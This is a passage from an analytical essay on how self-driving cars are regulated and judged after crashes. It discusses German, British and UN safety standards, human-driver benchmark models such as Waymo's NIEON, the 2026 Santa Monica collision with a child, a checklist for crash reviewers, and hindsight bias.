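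The allowance for lack of knowledge also applies to designers. If nobody could have known when the car went on sale that its sensors would misread a new kind of scooter, the first such crash is not evidence of carelessness. But a designer keeps learning after release and can change the software, so the excuse gets weaker with every similar report. Nobody revisited the altitude limit that kept the collision-avoidance system silent before the Washington air collision, although the original reason for it no longer applied.

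The limits of the emergency doctrine also apply here, and they matter more for designers than for drivers. A manufacturer chooses how fast its cars pass parked vehicles, so it helps create many of the emergencies they face. It can also foresee nearly all of these emergencies as a type, though not any particular one. A passenger who grabs the wheel, or a remote operator who has two seconds to respond, can still claim the ordinary leniency.

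### What the standards for machines require

Germany has gone furthest in writing rules for these dilemmas into law. Its Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021, and a decree on approving and operating the cars followed in June 2022. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) explain in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the Act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life when harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable. If the car must endanger one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

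This rules out very little in the street case, because all three options endanger a person. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the Act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a car may treat someone who broke a traffic rule differently from someone who did not. That could decide whether the car endangers the pedestrian or an uninvolved person on the pavement. Kirchmair (2023) concludes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the Act is not a model for other countries because it avoids regulating dilemmas fully. He thinks that states' duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights gives minimising harm a prominent role, perhaps even when this means weighing some lives against others.

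Britain sets a general level of safety instead. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

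*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as being aware of risks in good time and "competent" as being able to handle the car well, which shows mainly in critical situations. For example, a careful driver slows down outside a school, and a competent driver brakes hard and straight when a child runs out.

The international rules are more technical. UN Regulation 157 (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving for part of a journey. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it forbids these systems to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and it uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that need no driver within a defined area.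 *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that both regulations require systems to be free of "unreasonable" risk, which regulators could measure by comparing accidents, rule violations or changes in traffic flow with those of a competent and careful driver. UN committees have also been drafting a regulation for automated driving in general.

None of these standards specifies whether the car in the street case should brake or swerve. The British and UN standards both rely on an imaginary human driver, so what they require depends heavily on how engineers model that driver.

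### Testing the imaginary driver

Regulation 157 contains two such models, and in both the driver can brake but not steer. In the simpler one, another car starts to change lanes, and the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. The driver then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared. In the other model, the driver brakes earlier and more gently, in proportion to the threat.

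Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both benchmark models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over. The simpler model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the drivers had, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. They conclude that the simpler model does not represent the careful and competent driver it is supposed to, and that the other is too careful.

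The three crashes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used only near-crashes, so every human driver in the sample had avoided crashing. An equally good driver might have crashed in a few of the same situations. But the disagreement between the models is still a problem, because a manufacturer could pass a test based on one model and fail a test based on the other.

Applying the simpler model's timings to the street case shows a different problem. At 50 km/h, the modelled driver would reach the pedestrian before starting to brake, so the collision would count as unpreventable. At 25 km/h, the same driver would stop nearly a metre short. The result therefore depends on the modelled driver's starting speed, and choosing that speed is a matter of care rather than competence.

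### How Waymo compares its cars with a modelled driver

Waymo uses a model called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the comparison. All of them worked for the company. It has five steps:

1. Build a simulation of an urgent conflict that somebody else started, such as a car running a red light. Most simulations use sensor data from a test track.
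2. Mark when the surprising event begins and when it is complete. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
3. Calculate the modelled driver's response time from the ramp-up time, using a straight line fitted to data from real drivers.
4. Simulate the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever turns out best.
5. Estimate the chance of serious injury in any collision, and compare the result with how Waymo's software handles the same conflict.

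The straight line shows that people respond faster when a danger develops faster. For example, if the response time were 0.4 seconds plus half the ramp-up time, a driver would respond in 0.5 seconds to a child who appeared within 0.2 seconds, and in 1.4 seconds to a car that drifted across over two seconds. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach as an alternative to fixed reaction times, which Markkula and colleagues also criticise.

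To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries. It must do so within each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so a good record with cars cannot make up for a bad one with pedestrians. Waymo gives the model a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes that part of the test harder. It also counts a collision as serious at a lower estimated risk for a child (1.5 per cent) than for an adult pedestrian (10 per cent).

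This is a demanding test of competence because the modelled driver, unlike any real one, always watches the road and can try three manoeuvres and keep the best. In simulations of real fatal crashes, the modelled driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when responding to someone else's mistake.

But the test leaves out two things that matter in the street case. It covers only conflicts that other people start, so it does not assess whether the car should have been going more slowly. It also does not estimate the risk that a swerve or sudden stop will lead to a collision with someone who had no part in the original conflict, so a policy that often endangered uninvolved people could still do well.

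### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to come out from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That impact would have had more than five times the energy, because a collision's energy rises with the square of the speed.

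The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms that the car was initially travelling at 17 mph and that it braked. It gives no impact speed and does not yet identify a cause. Investigators established from video that the girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it.

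The claim about the human driver is believable. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap between 6 and 14 mph means the driver started braking about a quarter of a second later, and a computer can easily react that much faster than a person.

The main objection is that the comparison starts too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that Waymo should compare its car with a careful driver who adjusts to the risks around them, and that a child appearing between cars at school drop-off time is not an exotic event. He accepts that models like NIEON are useful but says they do not show whether a car should have been more cautious before the child became visible. His argument resembles the Supreme Court's rejection of "chronological blinders" in *Barnes*, although that case concerns police force and does not govern car makers.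 The emergency doctrine supports him more directly, because it does not excuse someone who should have seen the danger coming.

A careful human driver going slightly slower could have done better than the car, despite slower reactions. If the car took 0.3 seconds to respond, as in the street case, a driver with the modelled human reactions travelling at 12 mph instead of 17 would have stopped about 60 centimetres short of the girl. This is only a rough calculation.

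It does not show that a careful person would have been driving at 12 mph. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* says the car was speeding because the limit outside the school is 15 mph. According to the NTSB, the collision happened about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25. The car was therefore well below the limit when it reached the girl, which also doesn't fit Koopman's description of a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". However, a car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, so its speed just before it left the slower zone also matters. The car had recently turned left from a stop sign, and it may have been going slowly because it was still accelerating, not because it had detected the school.

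NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal investigation five days after the crash. The investigation covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, how the car is meant to behave near schools, and whether it keeps to posted speed limits. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, calls on Waymo to release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind another car.

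In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model meant to simulate how a careful and competent driver thinks and acts, not only how quickly they react. This could answer Koopman's objection, but only if the simulation begins early enough for the modelled driver to slow down before anyone steps out.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has the car's records can ask four questions about a crash.

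| Question | Records to check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Was the danger foreseeable earlier? | Speed and detected objects for the half minute before the crash | The car had detected children or a blocked view and did not slow down |
| Were the estimates calibrated? | Predictions and what followed, from all journeys | People turn up much more often than the car predicted |
| Was the policy followed? | Software version, options considered and their scores | The car chose an option that its own policy ranked lower |
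| Who bore the risk across many cases? | Injuries and near misses for each group, per mile | Total harm falls while one group's harm rises |

A reviewer should first ask what NHTSA is asking about the Santa Monica crash, which is whether the car was cautious enough near a school. The reviewer should examine the designers' decisions as well as the car's records. If the car didn't slow down because its designers never programmed it to treat schools as dangerous at half past eight in the morning, its records will look normal.

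The car's estimates are calibrated if events it gives a 5 per cent chance happen about 5 per cent of the time. If the car in the street case gives a 5 per cent chance of a person on the pavement in each of 1,000 situations, there should be somebody there in about 50, though anything from about 36 to 64 could easily be luck. If there was somebody there in 90, the estimate was too low, and the car was swerving onto the pavement when the oncoming lane was about as good. With only 20 situations, even finding somebody there in three would prove little.

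Engineers don't have to wait for 1,000 emergencies, because a car can make the same prediction whenever it approaches a parked van and check it while driving past. They must include these uneventful journeys. If they looked only at crashes that hit someone on the pavement, somebody would have been there every time, and even a perfect estimate would seem far too low.

Checking whether the car followed its policy also helps distinguish a bad policy from bad perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It gives two possible reasons: the car gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the car may have done what its policy required, so engineers need to change the weights or the ranking. In the second, the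 policy may be fine, and changing it could make the car drive worse in other situations.

Deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all requires data from a whole fleet. Slotkin (*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, 2026) cites Waymo's own figures for more than 220 million miles, which show 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers have on the same roads, and 93 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. These are very good results, and they count for much more in that decision than one collision does.

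Overall safety figures do not settle whether the cars are careful enough near schools. Only a small share of the miles will have been driven outside a school at drop-off time, so the cars could do badly there without much effect on the total. For years, American airbags saved lives overall while increasing the risk to children. A reviewer should therefore ask for separate figures wherever there is a specific reason to suspect a problem, though with enough small groups, some will look bad by chance.

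All four checks require access to the records. When a manufacturer withholds them, as Tesla did with its accounts of the two cars that stopped on freeways, outsiders cannot tell whether a crash resulted from a bad policy or from bad luck.

### Hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), one group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought the risk was high enough to justify it. Another group had much the same information but also learned that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about the bias made no significant difference.

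The street case shows why it is so hard to resist. If the car always swerves onto the pavement, it will seriously injure about 45 people there in 1,000 emergencies. The hidden cyclist and the person on the pavement are never both present, so the oncoming lane will be empty in all 45 cases. Each time, an investigator could truthfully write that swerving into that lane would have spared everyone. But a car that always swerved into the oncoming lane would seriously injure about 90 cyclists, and each time the investigator could truthfully write that swerving onto the pavement would have spared everyone.

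A bad outcome is still evidence about a policy, though not proof. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent confident that the 5 per cent estimate is right, and thinks that otherwise the true figure is 30 per cent. If the car finds someone on the pavement in its first emergency, the reviewer's confidence should fall to 60 per cent, and if it happens again in the next emergency, to 20 per cent. One crash is a good reason to check the estimate, and after two in a row it makes sense to stop using the estimate until someone has checked it.

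One practical safeguard is to have reviewers judge the policy before they learn the outcome. They could look at the car's records up to the moment it acted, mixed with records from similar situations that ended harmlessly, and say what the car should have done in each. Before release, designers can also write down which risks they accepted and why, so nobody has to reconstruct their reasoning after someone is hurt.

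Good outcomes can also mislead people. In December 2025, according to the NTSB, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after its cars had passed stopped school buses, which drivers must not do while children are getting on or off. More incidents followed in Austin, Texas, in January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. A reviewer who looked only at injuries would have missed that the cars were repeatedly breaking a rule that exists because children run out from behind buses.
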